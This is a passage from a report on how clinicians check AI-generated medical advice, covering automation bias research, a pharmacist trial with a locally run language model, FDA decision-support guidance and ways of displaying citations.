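More training also had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09) in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, where 20 radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases. The researchers want larger groups to confirm this. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. These findings are a concern for OpenEvidence, whose heaviest users are early in their careers and often ask about other specialties.

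*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no sign that doctors simply copied an AI system. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But this result describes the average note, so it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. The notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway.

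### Two pharmacists and 213 prescriptions

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* comes closest to testing how clinicians check AI output with the source in front of them. Two junior pharmacists at a Chinese teaching hospital reviewed 213 past prescriptions. The hospital ran the model, Qwen3-14B, on its own server, so patient data never left its network. The system matched each drug by its code and gave the model the relevant parts of the package insert. Each alert included the supporting text from the insert, and the pharmacist could accept, revise or dismiss the alert.

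Each pharmacist reviewed half of the prescriptions alone and the other half with the model's alerts, with a two-week break between rounds. Every prescription therefore had one review with alerts and one without, by different pharmacists. Senior pharmacists had independently judged 62 of the prescriptions to be inappropriate and 151 to be sound.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
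|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught (of 62) | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Sound prescriptions passed (of 151) | 142 | 136 | 146 |
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | Not counted | 1.12 minutes |

The model raised 15 false alarms. The pharmacists dismissed ten and accepted five, although each alert linked to the insert text. With only 15 cases, the true share of false alarms such pharmacists would accept could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The pharmacists also overruled one correct alert. The researchers don't report whether the pharmacists read the insert text before deciding.

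Review time may have halved because text beside an alert makes checking quick, or because the pharmacists approved the 136 prescriptions without alerts after little more than a glance. Even then, they would have missed no inappropriate prescriptions, because the model had flagged every one. The study therefore can't show what pharmacists do when the model misses an error, and the researchers warn that busy staff could examine unflagged prescriptions too lightly.

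The sample was also unusual in that it contained no contraindications or clinically significant drug interactions. The model had no access to kidney function, allergies or earlier medicines, so it could not have caught the error in the 74-year-old's dose. Nearly 30% of the prescriptions were inappropriate, and about 80% of the model's alerts were correct. The researchers estimate that if only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate, about 35% of alerts would be correct.

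### Whether clinicians open the sources

These trials measured whether clinicians accepted advice, not whether they checked it. A doctor can reject a wrong suggestion from experience alone, or accept it after reading a source that seems to support it. Nonalgorithmic argues that researchers rarely measure how often clinicians check an answer against a source, or whether they keep checking as their trust grows. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found eleven peer-reviewed evaluations of the service up to January 2026. The *JAMA* study covered far more clinicians than any trial could, but it described their questions, not what they did with the answers. The missing figure is the share of citations that clinicians open, by specialty and type of question. OpenEvidence could probably calculate it from its own records.

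A registered study, *OpenEvidence Safety and Comparative Efficacy of Four LLMs in Clinical Practice*, can show how often checking an OpenEvidence answer changes a medical resident's decision. Residents first state a conclusion based on the answer. They then consult a reference resource, state a final conclusion and record whether the reference changed their minds. Because every resident has to check, the study can't show how many would have done so unprompted.

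The effect of a source's prestige is also uncertain. A respected name might lead clinicians to accept a sentence without opening the link, but neither the consultation trial nor the pharmacist trial varied the type of source. Feng and colleagues' comparison suggested that an answer can seem well sourced even to readers who see no citations. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong sentence with a link to a WHO guideline, a link to Wikipedia or no link, then record whether they accept the sentence and whether they open the link.

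A clinician also has little reason to open the sources of an answer that confirms their plan, so they can miss a mistake that the plan and the answer share. Common Sense Family Doctor describes a 2025 study of five primary care cases in which OpenEvidence's recommendations mostly reinforced the physicians' plans.

Checking a report from memory may also become harder. Nonalgorithmic discusses a brain-imaging experiment in which Scarampi and colleagues showed 36 young adults pictures and told them to remember them, forget them, or rely on a later reminder. When participants expected a reminder, a program trained on the scans classified 76% of those moments as forgetting. Remembering pictures for a few minutes is very different from remembering drug doses over a career, but a doctor who no longer remembers the usual dose can catch a wrong one only by opening the source.

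### The FDA's test

US law treats the ability to check as the dividing line between some software that the FDA regulates as a medical device and some that it doesn't. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records, studies and guidelines.
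- It supports or makes recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance interprets the condition on independent review. It recommends that developers state the software's purpose and required inputs, and describe in plain language how it works and how they validated it. The output should also show the relevant patient facts and note any that are missing. Developers should put the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

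Two of the FDA's examples resemble the systems discussed here. One program, which ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, meets the condition. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, shows which studies best match the patient and lists warnings from the current drug label. Another program ranks depression treatments in a similar way but doesn't meet the condition. It shows the clinician which patient information it used, but it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

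By that standard, a bare list of links at the end of a report would probably fail. The links may lead to abstracts instead of full study reports, and the list doesn't show which source supports which recommendation, how the source fits the patient, or what the software didn't know about her. A list of links to current guidelines, with the patient's details matched to each recommendation, would be much more likely to meet the standard. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may use other methods if a clinician can still independently review the basis for each recommendation.

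The condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a product could meet it even if nobody ever opened a source. The FDA considers automation bias when deciding whether a clinician can review a recommendation, but the only support it cites is a 2004 article from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA also says in its guidance that some developers may need usability testing. Such tests would supply the missing evidence if they recorded how often clinicians opened sources and caught planted errors.

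Another of the FDA's examples, which resembles a MedicalOS recommendation, is software that suggests a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. MedicalOS named the disease only as "Pneumonia", so a clinician reading its recommendation couldn't tell whether it accounted for a recent hospital stay.

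### Ways of showing a source

The work needed to check a statement depends on how the report displays its sources. The table extends the earlier estimate to four designs. The times are assumed, not measured, and cover only finding the relevant passage in the source and comparing it with the sentence in the report. The last column shows how many statements a clinician could check in the 4 minutes that the draft saved.

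| Design | Time per statement | Time for 20 statements | Checked in 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list at the end | 3 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 |
| Link beside each sentence | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 |
| Link to the exact section of a label | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 4 |
| Quotation beside each sentence | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 8 |

When a report lists its sources at the end, as MedicalOS's medical reports do, the clinician first has to work out which source supports which sentence. The MedicalOS report viewer lets clinicians search for a keyword or jump to a line, which helps them find a claim in the report but not the evidence for it in a source.

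A link beside each sentence shows clinicians which source supports it, but can open a label or guideline many pages long. Linking to the exact section solves this, and the standard section codes in drug labels make it practical. A link can also be too narrow, so a link for a dose should open the whole dosing section, including the advice on kidney disease.

A quotation is the fastest kind of citation to check, and a program can confirm that it appears word for word in the source. But Zhang and colleagues found that models often quote too little to support everything in a report's sentence. A clinician may then doubt a correct claim, or see a matching dose and assume that the quotation supports the rest of the sentence. Quotations also leave out context, so each needs a link to the surrounding text.

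Clinicians can use evidence grades, such as OpenEvidence's letters, to spot advice that rests on case reports. But an A doesn't show that the sentence matches its source or suits the patient, and it might discourage a clinician from looking further.

Marking unsupported sentences could save clinicians the most time, because they would open sources only for the marked sentences. But the marks depend on the checker's accuracy, and in a report with few errors, false alarms would outnumber correct marks. Unmarked sentences could also look approved, much as unflagged prescriptions did to the pharmacists. It would be safer to mark every dose, interaction and contraindication that has no source at all, since a program can detect a missing source more reliably than weak support.

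*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training, examined a related kind of mark. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry, the trial combined a statement of the model's general accuracy with colour-coded confidence signals for each case. However, high confidence does not show that a claim is well supported. A model can assign high confidence to a threshold from an outdated guideline, and a reassuring colour would then steer the clinician away from a sentence that needs checking.

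None of these designs helps with the judgement about the patient unless the system also displays the patient's data. For the 74-year-old, the report could show the label's kidney threshold of 30 mL per minute beside her estimate of 23, with the weight and creatinine used to calculate it. The clinician could then see within seconds that the standard dose is wrong for her.
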